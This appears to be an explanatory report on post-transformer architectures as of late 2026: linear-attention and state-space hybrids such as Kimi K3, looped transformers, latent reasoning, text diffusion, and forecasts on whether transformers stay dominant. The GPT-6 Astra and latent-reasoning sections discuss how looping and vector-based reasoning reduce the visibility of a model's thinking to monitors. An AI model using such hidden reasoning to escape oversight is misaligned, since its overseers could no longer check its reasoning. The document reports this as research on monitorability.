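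## Replacing attention: linear attention, state-space models and hybrids

Alternatives have come closer to replacing attention than any other part of the transformer. As of late 2026, several leading open-weight models use linear attention or a state-space model in most of their layers, though none has dropped standard attention entirely. Linear attention saves a lot of memory but makes exact recall harder, and researchers disagree about what the linear layers contribute besides saving memory.

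### From attention to a fixed-size memory

Softmax needs a particular query and a particular key together before it can compute their weight, so the software has to keep every past key until the next query arrives. Linear attention, which Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes this obstacle. In its simplest form it drops softmax and uses the raw dot products as weights:

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}(q_t\cdot k_i)\,v_i=\Big(\sum_{i\le t}v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\,q_t=S_t\,q_t$$

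The term $v_i k_i^{\top}$ is a grid of numbers. Its entry in row *a* and column *b* is entry *a* of the value multiplied by entry *b* of the key. The rearranged formula gives the same answer, but the query now stands outside the sum. The model can add up the grids as it goes through the text, before it has any query, and store only their total, *S*. Each token adds one grid:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top}$$

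In the earlier example, "The cat slept", keys had four entries and values had two. After three tokens the memory is:

$$S_3=\begin{pmatrix}5&15&0&10\\15&5&20&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying *S* by the query of "slept", (2, 0, 1, 0), gives (10, 50). Adding up the tokens one by one gives the same result, since the dot products were 0, 4 and 2, and 0 × (10, 0) + 4 × (0, 10) + 2 × (5, 5) = (10, 50). Ordinary attention gave (2.1, 7.9), which is on a different scale but also comes mostly from "cat". After a million tokens, *S* would still have eight entries.

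Raw dot products can be negative and don't sum to 1, so they aren't proper weights. Early versions of linear attention applied a function to the queries and keys to keep the products positive, then divided each one by the total. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that many newer versions leave out the division.

### Overwriting and fading

Plain linear attention can only add to its memory. SGLang's guide to Kimi K3 gives the example of a man who lives in Beijing at the start of a text and later moves to Shanghai. Both facts go into the grid under nearly the same key, so a query about where he lives returns a blend of the two cities.

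A design called DeltaNet corrects this with the delta rule. Before writing, the model reads what the memory already returns for the new key, and then it writes only the difference between that and the new value:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction, and the model computes it for each token. Suppose the memory returns 1 for some key of length 1, and the new value is 4. Plain linear attention adds them, so the next reading for that key is 5. The delta rule replaces the old value when β is 1, giving a reading of 4, and gives 2.5 when β is 0.5.

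The delta rule changes only what the memory returns for similar keys. Old material on other subjects stays in the grid and interferes with later readings, so newer designs also fade the memory a little at each token. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the whole grid by one number between 0 and 1. KDA, the mixer in Kimi K3, uses 128 such numbers for each head, one for each entry of the key:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}D_t+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}D_t k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

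$D_t$ holds the 128 fading rates, which the model computes from the current token. A column that keeps 99.9 percent of its contents at each token still has about 37 percent after a thousand tokens, while one that keeps 90 percent has lost almost everything after fifty. One head can hold some information across a chapter and other information for only a sentence. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that KDA turns into Gated DeltaNet if all 128 rates are equal. KDA still has only one β per token in each head, so it can't correct some columns more strongly than others.

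Fading also gives the model information about word order, because an early token's contribution has faded more times than a recent one's. K3 relies on this instead of a separate position encoding. Raschka knew of no earlier frontier-level model that had no position encoding in any layer.

### Mamba and its relatives

State-space models come from control theory, where engineers describe a system by a list of numbers, called its state, and a rule for updating it. Early versions for language used the same update rule whatever the text contained. Mamba, from 2023, made the rule depend on the current token, so the model could keep some inputs and drop others. According to Fichtl and colleagues, Mamba-2 is a little less flexible but trains much faster on modern chips.

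State-space models and linear attention grew out of different mathematics, but their recent versions are closely related. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) write Mamba-2 as $S_t=\gamma_t S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top}$, which is linear attention with one fading rate per token and no delta rule.

| Mixer | How old memory fades | Corrects old entries? | Model that uses it |
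|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | It doesn't | No | None of the leading models |
| Lightning Attention | At a fixed rate for each head | No | MiniMax-01 |
| Mamba-2 | At one rate, recomputed for each token | No | Nemotron 3 |
| Gated DeltaNet | At one rate, recomputed for each token | Yes | Qwen3.5 |
| KDA | At 128 rates, recomputed for each token | Yes | Kimi K3 |

### How much memory a hybrid saves

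A K3 head uses keys and values of 128 numbers each. Ordinary attention would store both, or 256 numbers, for every token. The KDA grid has 128 × 128, or 16,384 numbers, as many as ordinary attention stores for 64 tokens. After a million tokens, the ordinary cache would hold 256 million numbers, about 15,600 times as many as the grid.

That figure is correct for a single head but overstates what the whole model saves. K3 stores the grid in four-byte numbers, while attention caches normally use two-byte numbers. K3's attention layers use a compressed cache more than 40 times smaller than the ordinary kind. K3 also has 24 attention layers whose caches keep growing.

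| Comparison at a million tokens | Reduction in memory |
|---|---|
| One KDA head against an uncompressed cache, counting numbers | 15,600 times |
| The same, counting bytes | 7,800 times |
| One KDA layer against K3's compressed cache, counting bytes | About 180 times |
| All of K3 against a model with 93 compressed attention layers | About 4 times |

The remaining attention layers limit how much memory a hybrid model saves. If it keeps attention in a quarter of its layers, its cache can't shrink by much more than three quarters, however little memory the other layers use.

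Linear attention also needs less arithmetic for long texts. Based on the count in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026), KDA takes about 115,000 FLOP per head to write one token, however long the text is. An uncompressed attention head needs about 512 FLOP for every earlier token. Attention therefore takes less arithmetic than KDA up to about 220 tokens, but about 4,500 times as much at a million tokens.

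### Why hybrids keep some attention

Full attention can retrieve any earlier token exactly, because each one has its own entry in the cache. A linear attention layer stores all its key-value associations in one shared matrix, so they can interfere with each other. If two keys are 60 degrees apart, a query that matches the first returns the first value plus half of the second. Only perpendicular keys avoid this interference, and a 128-dimensional space has at most 128 perpendicular directions. If a head stores more associations than that, some of them must interfere.

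The main difficulty is that the model has to choose what to write into the grids before it knows which detail a later question will concern. Storage space is less of a problem, since K3's grids for one conversation take up about 430 megabytes, while the text of a million tokens takes up a few megabytes. A full-attention layer can wait until the question arrives to choose which details to use. This matters when a user asks about an invoice number on page 3 after 300 more pages, or when a coding agent needs the exact name of a function it read an hour ago.

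The delta rule and finer fading reduce the problem. In reading notes on *Kimi Linear*, jianyuh (2025) reports that KDA scored perfectly on two artificial recall tests of up to 2,048 tokens, while Mamba-2 failed them. But 2,048 tokens is about 0.2 percent of the length K3 accepts.

Qiao and colleagues tested where hybrids get their long-range information. They took hybrids of about 100 million parameters in which full attention alternated with either sliding-window attention (over nearby tokens only) or a recurrent mixer (Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet). They then blocked one kind of layer at a time from using text more than about 2,048 tokens back. Blocking the full-attention layers made the models much worse at predicting words that depended on distant text, while blocking the others had little effect. In a second test, they hid a fact in a long text and trained a simple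 classifier to find it in each layer's output. The classifier's accuracy rose almost only at full-attention layers in the middle of the network.

So the linear layers in these models did almost none of the long-range retrieval, even though their memory could in principle reach back to the first token. Qiao and colleagues did not test KDA, and their models were thousands of times smaller than K3. But if the same pattern holds at larger scale, removing a hybrid's remaining attention layers would save much more memory, and the model would lose most of its ability to find details far back in the text.

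### Kimi Linear's comparison with full attention

The best public evidence that a hybrid can match full attention comes from Moonshot's *Kimi Linear*, which compares three models trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe, changing only the mixer. Each model had 48 billion parameters, with 3 billion active per token. One used full attention throughout, and the other two were hybrids. MMLU-Pro is a test of academic multiple-choice questions, and RULER tests retrieval and reasoning over long texts, here 128,000 tokens.

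| Design | MMLU-Pro | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 47.2 | 81.3 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 47.9 | 80.5 |
| Hybrid with KDA | 51.0 | 84.3 |

MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a gap of 3.8 points. The hybrid also used up to 75 percent less cache, and *Kimi Linear* reports that it ran up to six times as fast as full attention at a million tokens. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid performed about as well as full attention, so the lead came from KDA's version of linear attention or from how well Moonshot had tuned it. Moonshot designed KDA and ran the comparison, and even a fair laboratory usually knows best how to tune its own method.

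Position encoding may also explain part of the gap. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, trained small models and found that full attention improved when only some of its layers used a position encoding. *Kimi Linear* removed the encoding from its attention layers. If the full-attention model used it in every layer, as is usual, then using it in only some layers might have closed part of the gap without any linear layers.

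### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3 uses the Kimi Linear architecture at 58 times the size. It repeats a group of three KDA layers and one full-attention layer 23 times and ends with one more full-attention layer, so 24 of its 93 layers (26 percent) use full attention. Across seven hybrids from 2026, the median share was one quarter, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). *Kimi Linear* had found that three linear layers to one full-attention layer gave the best balance of quality and efficiency. The agreement could mean that a quarter is close to the best share, or that laboratories copy a ratio that already works.

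K3 replaced most of its attention across tokens but added attention between layers. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds to a single residual stream, so a late layer can't separate out what an early layer contributed. K3 saves a summary after every 12 layers, and each layer mixes the saved summaries using softmax weights, much as ordinary attention mixes tokens. According to Raschka's description of Moonshot's report, this adds about 4 percent overhead in training and 2 percent in use, for a small but consistent gain.

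Kimi estimates that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. That figure combines the effects of KDA, the links between layers, the mixture-of-experts design and better training data, so it doesn't show how much the change of mixer contributed. The comparison in *Kimi Linear* isolates the mixer but is much smaller.

According to Chen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a Moonshot researcher said the team kept full attention in the 24 layers because it had not yet found a better design and did not want to change too much at once. These layers were a poor fit for coding agents, which repeatedly add long tool outputs to an already long conversation. K3's compressed cache helps when a model writes many tokens after a short prompt. To read a long addition, the server must either unpack the cache, which takes a lot of memory, or work on it in compressed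 form, which can take up to 3.4 times as many FLOP per token.

In August 2026 the SemiAnalysis team suspected that Moonshot would replace these layers in a future model such as Kimi K4. Moonshot replaced them sooner, in K3.1 Pro in November. The 24 layers now use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which a small learned component picks up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query and the layer applies ordinary attention only to those. In a million-token text, that is about 0.2 percent of the positions. Any earlier token could be chosen for the next query, so the server has to keep the whole cache. K3.1 Pro therefore combines sparse attention, which mainly saves arithmetic and memory traffic, with linear attention, which also saves storage.

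### Other models of 2026

Developers agree that full attention in every layer is too expensive for very long texts, but they have chosen different replacements.

| Model | Mixers | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | KDA, with full attention in a quarter of layers | Mixer change |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | KDA, with sparse attention in a quarter of layers | Mixer and component change |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | KDA, with full and sparse attention | Mixer and component change |
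| Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet and full attention | Mixer change |
| Nemotron 3 | Mamba-2 and full attention | Mixer change |
| GLM-5.3 and MiniMax-M3 | Sparse attention | Component change |
| DeepSeek V4 | Attention over compressed tokens, with two strengths of compression | Component change |
| Gemma 4 | Sliding-window and full attention | Component change |

DeepSeek V4 is the most important counterexample to a general move toward linear attention. It compresses the stored tokens but still applies softmax to them, so it can weigh separate entries for different parts of the text. Liu and colleagues call such models hybrids because they mix several kinds of attention, but DeepSeek V4 has no linear attention or state-space layers. The Chinese company Zhipu has released GLM-5.3 without linear attention and GLM-5.3-Flash with it.

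Mamba layers have also appeared in large hybrids. The best-known early one, Jamba, is now old. It has 52 billion parameters and combines Mamba, attention and a mixture of experts. Fichtl and colleagues report that it performed about as well as Llama 2 70B and needed about 4 gigabytes of cache for 256,000 tokens, while a comparable transformer needed 32.

### What the linear layers contribute

Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on the idea that linear layers do anything that simpler methods can't. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, makes the more direct challenge. It compares two ways of removing the growing cache from an existing transformer. One is to convert the model to linear attention and retrain it briefly, as researchers had already done with a number of models. In the other, which needs no training, each token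 attends only to the first four tokens of the text and a window of recent ones.

With a 64-token window, this simple method had the better average score across six knowledge and reasoning tests for nine of eleven original models. One of those wins, for QwQ-32B, is doubtful because the paper reports identical scores on all six tests with and without the window, while every other model lost about 3 to 6 points on MMLU, one of the six tests.

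The tests that required longer answers or longer memory were harder for both methods. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, gave these results:

| Version | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with full attention | 75.6 | 64.0 |
| Window of 64 tokens | 0.0 | 12.8 |
| Window of 512 tokens | 41.7 | 39.6 |
| Best conversion to linear attention | 29.6 | 45.1 |

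Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues also hid a fact in a text of about 4,000 tokens. On one version of this test, Llama 3.1 8B with only a 128-token window found the fact 12.6 percent of the time. Two models that combined linear attention with a window of the same size found it 0 and 0.2 percent of the time, so the window alone did better only because the linear versions failed almost completely.

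These results are weak evidence about K3 because all the models learned with full attention and then had it removed, and the comparison left out hybrids that keep some full-attention layers. According to the paper, linear attention may do better in models that developers train with it from the start. The results more strongly imply that a laboratory can't cheaply turn an existing transformer into a good purely linear model, so it will probably have to keep some full attention or train from scratch.

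Lan and colleagues, some of them at ByteDance, worked on the first option. How well a converted hybrid works depends heavily on which layers keep full attention, and there are about 10²² ways to choose 24 of the 93 layers in a model as deep as K3. Their method, FlashMorph, gives each layer an adjustable setting between its original attention and a linear substitute, then tunes all the settings together on retrieval exercises. It needs about 20 million tokens, compared with 50 billion for one earlier method. Tuning the settings together matters because two layers may do the same job, so the model can lose either one but not both.

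Qiao and colleagues raise a deeper objection, because they trained hybrids from scratch. They compared full attention with six hybrids, three with sliding windows of different sizes and three with recurrent mixers. The main experiments covered four model sizes and several amounts of training text. All seven designs had nearly the same loss on short texts. On long texts they differed at first, but the gaps nearly disappeared with more training. The kind of efficient layer mostly affected how quickly the full-attention layers learned to retrieve distant information.

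Surprisingly, hybrids with wide windows of 2,048 tokens learned long-range retrieval more slowly than those with narrow ones. Qiao and colleagues think a wide window already supplies most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so training puts little pressure on the full-attention layers to search further back.

If this holds for large models, the choice between KDA and a sliding window matters less than Moonshot's results suggest, and a laboratory could get much of the benefit by changing a component. But Liu and colleagues found that which hybrid did better depended on text length. They trained hybrids of 376 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens in passages of 4,000 tokens, then on 5 billion more in passages of 32,000. Linear hybrids did better on texts no longer than those in training. Sliding-window hybrids did better on longer texts, but fell behind the linear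 hybrids after the second round of training. Developers able to train on very long texts, as Moonshot is, therefore have more reason to choose linear attention.

Qiao and colleagues disagree with *Kimi Linear* mainly about whether linear layers improve quality or only reduce computing costs. They found no gain in quality, but they did not test KDA, used full attention in half the layers instead of a quarter, and trained on passages of at most 16,000 tokens. Moonshot tested a much larger model but had a stake in the outcome. The cost savings are well established, but the evidence for better quality comes mostly from one company's experiments. An independent comparison at tens of billions of parameters would do more to settle the question than further small studies.

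### Hybrids against the best closed models

Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model at its release in July 2026. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that it consistently ranked in the top three on the benchmarks Moonshot published. But Moonshot said in its announcement that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and that users would notice the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

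K3 uses linear attention in three quarters of its layers and still beat open rivals that use attention throughout. This doesn't show that linear attention made it better, because K3 was also the largest open-weight model. The gap to the closed models is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published the designs of their leading models, some of which may be hybrids. A difference in training compute, data or reinforcement learning could easily produce a gap of this size.

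## Adding hidden computation: looped layers, latent reasoning and text diffusion

Hybrid models change how information moves between tokens, but like an ordinary transformer, a hybrid passes each token through its layers once before producing a word. Three other designs add computation between one readable output and the next. A looped transformer repeats some or all of its layers. A model with latent reasoning feeds its internal vectors, rather than words, back into itself. A text diffusion model revises a whole block of text over many passes. All three keep the transformer's attention and feed-forward layers.

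### How a looped transformer works

Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, a survey of the field, describe the design with three functions:

$$h_0=P(x),\qquad h_{r+1}=F(h_r)\ \text{ for } r=0,\dots,R-1,\qquad y=G(h_R)$$

*P* turns the input tokens into vectors and may include a few ordinary layers, called the prelude. *F* is the group of layers that the model repeats *R* times, always with the same parameters. *G*, called the coda, turns the final vectors into a prediction. In "The cat slept", the vector for "slept" comes out of the last repeated layer and goes back into the first repeated layer. The model scores the vocabulary for the next word only after the last pass.

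Suppose a model has 20 layers of 100 million parameters each and runs all of them three times. The table compares it with two ordinary transformers, assuming two bytes and two FLOP per parameter.

| | 20 layers, run once | 20 layers, run three times | 60 different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 billion | 2 billion | 6 billion |
| Memory for parameters | 4 gigabytes | 4 gigabytes | 12 gigabytes |
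| FLOP to write one token | 4 billion | 12 billion | 12 billion |
| Layers' worth of KV cache | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Consecutive layer steps per token | 20 | 60 | 60 |

The looped model has the same reasoning depth as the 60-layer model and does the same amount of arithmetic, but it stores a third of the parameters. It doesn't save cache memory, because each layer receives different vectors on each pass and so produces different keys and values. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a paper on looped coding models, calls this cache growth a serious obstacle on devices with little memory. The growth may be avoidable. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping, McLeish and colleagues let later passes overwrite the cache entries of earlier ones, and their model did no worse on a conversation test when the cache had room for only four passes.

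Looping usually doesn't reduce memory traffic either, because a GPU has to fetch the parameters again on each pass. Running each layer twice in a row, before moving to the next, can change this. Le and colleagues cite a test on an iPhone 13 of a 125-million-parameter model that ran each of its 30 layers this way. It took 16.0 milliseconds, compared with 15.6 when each layer ran once and 29.0 with 60 different layers. The second run probably added so little time because the layers were small enough for their parameters to stay close to the arithmetic circuits between runs.

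### What the extra passes are worth

Geiping and colleagues built Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has eight layers and repeats the middle four. With 32 passes, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer steps. The team varied the number of passes at random during training so that users could later choose how much computation to use.

The first two training runs failed. In one, the vectors for all the tokens in a text became nearly identical. In the other, the model learned to ignore the loop and predicted equally well with one pass or 32. The third run worked after changes that included a lower learning rate. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the finished model solved none of the problems with one pass and 35 to 42 percent with 32, depending on how strictly the answers are scored. More passes also make the model slower. Le and colleagues report that Huginn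 wrote 726 tokens per second with 8 passes and 201 with 32.

Huginn's gain from extra passes doesn't show that looping beats using the same compute for more layers. Saunshi and colleagues, whose results Le and colleagues summarise, compared models that all ran 24 layer steps and trained on 250 billion tokens. Running 12 layers twice gave a higher average score on mathematical word problems than running 24 different layers (34.3 against 29.3), but the looped model was worse at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40. The advantage in mathematics also depended on how the 24 steps were divided. Compared with the 24-layer model, eight layers run three times scored 0.9 points lower, six layers run four times scored 0.5 higher, and four layers run six times scored 4.5 lower.

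Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, put a number on the loss in text prediction. They trained 116 small models that all ran 20 layer steps per token, with one, two, four or eight passes through the repeated part. They then worked out how many ordinary parameters would give the same loss:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=N_{\text{once}}+r^{0.46}N_{\text{rec}}$$

$N_{\text{once}}$ counts the parameters used once, $N_{\text{rec}}$ counts those in the loop, and *r* is the number of passes. With an exponent of 1, a repeated layer would be as good as a new one. With an exponent of 0.46, four passes make the looped parameters as useful as about 1.9 times as many used once, but require four times the arithmetic. A looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with 1 billion. The gap remained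 in one pair of models trained with about 20 times more compute.

This is probably because running a layer again doesn't give the model anywhere new to store facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, but that looped ones were much better at combining facts. The paper's Ouro models, from ByteDance and several universities, run the whole stack of layers four times. The versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. This reduces storage but not arithmetic, because four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as many FLOP as one pass through 10.4 billion.

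Looping has produced its best results on hard reasoning problems. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) trained Ouro-2.6B with a reinforcement-learning method that rewards every pass, not just the last. The model scored 26.7 percent on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 3.33 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and used 2.63 times as many FLOP per token. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so these scores correspond to eight correct answers for Ouro and one for Qwen. The two models were also trained with different reinforcement-learning methods, which may explain some of the gap.

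Looping seems to suit mixture-of-experts models, because the router can send a token to different experts on each pass. Meta's *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) found that the benefit of extra passes levels off, but later when the model has more experts. The researchers also trained a looped model and an ordinary one with equal compute; the looped model had less than half as many parameters and was trained on about half as much text.

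| | Ordinary model, 2.9 billion parameters | Looped model, 1.3 billion parameters, four passes |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token, relative to the ordinary model | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BBH) | 29.8 | 31.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 39.8 | 27.1 |
| Average of 14 tests | 50.2 | 46.7 |

The looped model kept up on reasoning but fell far behind on trivia, as expected from Ouro's results. A fifth pass raised its average by only 0.2 points. All these models are very small by current standards (Kimi K3 has about 800 times as many parameters as Huginn), so they provide little evidence of how much a leading laboratory would gain.

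### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra would be the strongest evidence that looping works at scale, if reports about it are right. On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released the model, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that had improved the model's performance but would make less of its thinking visible. The technique was recurrent depth, another name for looping. According to Kahn, OpenAI used it for only part of the model.

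OpenAI came close to confirming this. Kahn reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several other researchers criticised the story for causing undue alarm, and said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

Pachocki also wrote that the computation graphs of OpenAI's most advanced models, including Astra, are less than twice as deep as GPT-4's, according to IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), a Chinese news report that translates his post. This limits the number of consecutive steps per token but not the number of loops. If GPT-4 had 100 layers (OpenAI has not published the real number), Astra could run just under 200 layer steps per token, such as 95 layers run twice or 19 layers run ten times. Either way, it would have far less hidden depth than a model that looped a full-sized stack dozens of times.

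Pachocki promised more details of the architecture. On November 10, he and colleagues published OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). According to its summary, "some architectural changes" improve the reasoning a model does without writing it out. The summary doesn't name the changes, so it is consistent with The Information's story but doesn't confirm it.

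Astra was among the strongest models at its release. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) reports that it scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent. Astra's lead was much smaller on an independent index of coding tasks. Raschka found it especially good at operating software and at 3D graphics, but treats the looping as a rumour.

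Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of this came from looping. Astra's training also differed from its predecessor's. Raschka cites reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Macs for reinforcement learning, which could explain much of Astra's skill with software. Kahn describes looping as a way to use less computing power per prompt, but a loop adds computation to each token, so any saving has to come from needing fewer parameters or writing fewer tokens for the same result.

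### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

In an ordinary reasoning model, later tokens can look up keys and values computed at earlier steps, but the last layer's output reaches them only through the chosen token. Huginn's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so each choice passes on at most 16 bits. The last layer's output vector has 5,280 numbers, or about 84,000 bits at 16 bits each, although a model may not use most of that capacity.

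Latent reasoning skips converting the model's final vector to a word. In Coconut, an early design that Zhu and colleagues describe, that vector becomes the next input, as a "continuous thought". The model can take several such steps before it returns to words. Ten latent steps in a row would let a 20-layer model do about 200 consecutive layer steps without producing any readable text in between.

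A loop repeats computation at one position in the text before producing a word, while latent reasoning adds positions that have no word. The two can be combined. Huginn can start each token's loop from the previous token's final vector, which saved one or two passes per token on average. LLoCoT, one of the designs in Le and colleagues' survey, runs a loop over latent positions before it writes an answer. On 128 coding prompts, it took 11.5 seconds, compared with 15.2 for a model that wrote out its reasoning, but its peak memory use was 6.3 gigabytes, compared with 3.3. The two models' answers may have differed in length and quality.

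So far, hidden reasoning has not replaced written reasoning in published research. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) searched Huginn's loop for intermediate results on arithmetic problems and found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning. Huginn also scored far higher on GSM8K when it could write down its steps. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a looped transformer can reproduce *m* steps of written reasoning in *m* passes, but their construction also needs *m* extra token positions, wider vectors and more attention heads.

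Some companies are betting that this will change. Zuzanna Stamirowska, chief executive of the startup Pathway, told Lorica in *What Comes After Transformers?* (2026) that putting reasoning into words "is not the optimal way to do reasoning". Pathway sells an alternative to transformers, and the model it was promoting has 150 million parameters.

### Refining a block of text over many passes

Text diffusion gives up writing from left to right. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma uses the same underlying transformer as Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active per token. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe how it writes:

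1. The model reads the prompt once and stores its keys and values.
2. It fills a "canvas" of 256 positions with random tokens.
3. It runs the whole canvas through the transformer and predicts a token for every position at once. Each position can draw on those after it as well as those before.
4. It keeps the tokens it is confident about and replaces the others with new random ones.
5. It also passes on a vector for each position, which averages the embeddings of the likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Then it returns to step 3.

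The model stops when its predictions settle, usually after 12 to 16 passes, with a maximum of 48. It then adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts a new one. In step 5, a position can hold several candidate words at once, so the canvas alone doesn't show all the information carried from one pass to the next.

Text diffusion does more arithmetic to reduce memory traffic. With 16 passes, DiffusionGemma does about 16 times as much arithmetic per token as Gemma 4, but it writes 256 tokens in 16 consecutive steps instead of 256. Gemma 4 fetches about 4 billion parameters for each token, or about 1,000 billion for 256 tokens. DiffusionGemma fetches at most 26 billion on each pass, or about 400 billion in total, and fewer if many of the tokens use the same experts. This helps when a GPU writes for one user, because memory traffic is then the limit. A server that already handles many users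 at once has less spare capacity for arithmetic, so the extra arithmetic may outweigh the savings in memory traffic.

### Why the same chips can run all three

| Design | What it keeps from the transformer | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer | The blocks, next-token prediction and writing from left to right | How many times the data passes through the blocks |
| Latent reasoning | The blocks, and usually next-token prediction for the answer | What the model receives as its next input |
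| Text diffusion | The blocks | The order of writing, and which tokens attention can reach |

Chips run all three designs well because nearly all the work is still matrix multiplication. Looping is a kind of recurrence, but it repeats over layers instead of over the text, so a GPU can process every token of a training passage in parallel on each pass. Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on 4,096 ordinary AMD GPUs. Their software reached 87 percent of the best matrix multiplication speed they measured on those chips when running on a single machine, and 41 to 51 percent across all the GPUs. A looped model also has few parameters relative to the compute it uses, which reduces traffic between GPUs.

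Looped models can also use existing software. Schwethelm and colleagues trained theirs with the standard FlashAttention kernels. Serving them takes more work because requests may need different numbers of passes, which leaves parts of the GPU idle. Le and colleagues cite a scheduler that raised throughput by 30 to 53 percent by filling these gaps. They also mention an analysis of Ouro's published code, which found that the code could pick an answer from an early pass but still ran all the later ones.

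Latent reasoning is the hardest of the three to train on GPUs. Each latent step needs the vector from the previous step, so the chip has to compute the steps in order, as it did with recurrent networks. This applies only to the latent steps, not to the whole text.

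## How likely the transformer is to stay dominant

A forecast of the transformer's future depends on whether a hybrid, a looped model or a text diffusion model still counts as a transformer. Two public forecasts of nearly the same question, for the same day, give 98 percent and 64 percent.

### The Rush-Frankle wager

The best-known forecast is a bet between two machine-learning researchers, Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle. According to *Is attention all you need?*, Manifold's prediction market on the bet, the question is whether a "Transformer-like model" will still be the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on January 1, 2027. Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, bet that it will, against Rush, who was then at Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face.

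Rush explained his side in an interview with Potts (2022), *Podcast episode*. He had become interested in S4, an early state-space model, and wanted to bet on a small academic lab inventing something new, though he already expected to lose. He thought developers of very large models would avoid major changes even if a better design existed, because they have to plan years ahead, gather the computing power and build the software. He also expected chip companies to build for the transformer, which would make alternatives harder to explore.

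Rush was partly right about state-space models, which some leading models now use alongside attention. The bet's wording leaves it unclear whether such hybrids count. One Manifold trader asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models and reported that they count if the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids but got only a fellow trader's opinion. In 2022, Rush wasn't sure whether diffusion models built from transformer blocks would count, and said he would have to ask Frankle.

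Frankle still has about a 95 percent chance of winning the bet. Kimi K3 is the hybrid that has come closest to making him lose. In blind tests by the evaluation company Arena in July 2026, developers preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). It also tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's broader text ranking. But both rankings come from one company, and American laboratories have released stronger models since. Frankle's main risk is that some of the best closed models turn out to be hybrids and that he and Rush decide hybrids don't count as transformers.

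### Why the forecasts disagree

The 98 percent comes from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which asks whether transformers will still lead on most language benchmarks and had 20 forecasters in November 2026. The 64 percent is the April 2026 price on the prediction market Manifold, with 129 traders. The seven months between them account for little of the gap, since Metaculus already showed 90 percent in February 2025 and Manifold showed 56 percent in August 2025.

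Uncertainty about whether hybrids count as transformers could explain more. Suppose everyone agrees there is a 60 percent chance that the leading models on January 1 will use attention in every layer, a 37 percent chance that they will be hybrids and a 3 percent chance that they will be something else. Someone sure that hybrids count would forecast 97 percent, someone sure that they don't would forecast 60 percent, and someone with no idea how Rush and Frankle would rule would forecast 78.5 percent. Manifold's traders are betting on how two people will settle a private wager, so they have more reason than Metaculus forecasters to worry about the ruling.

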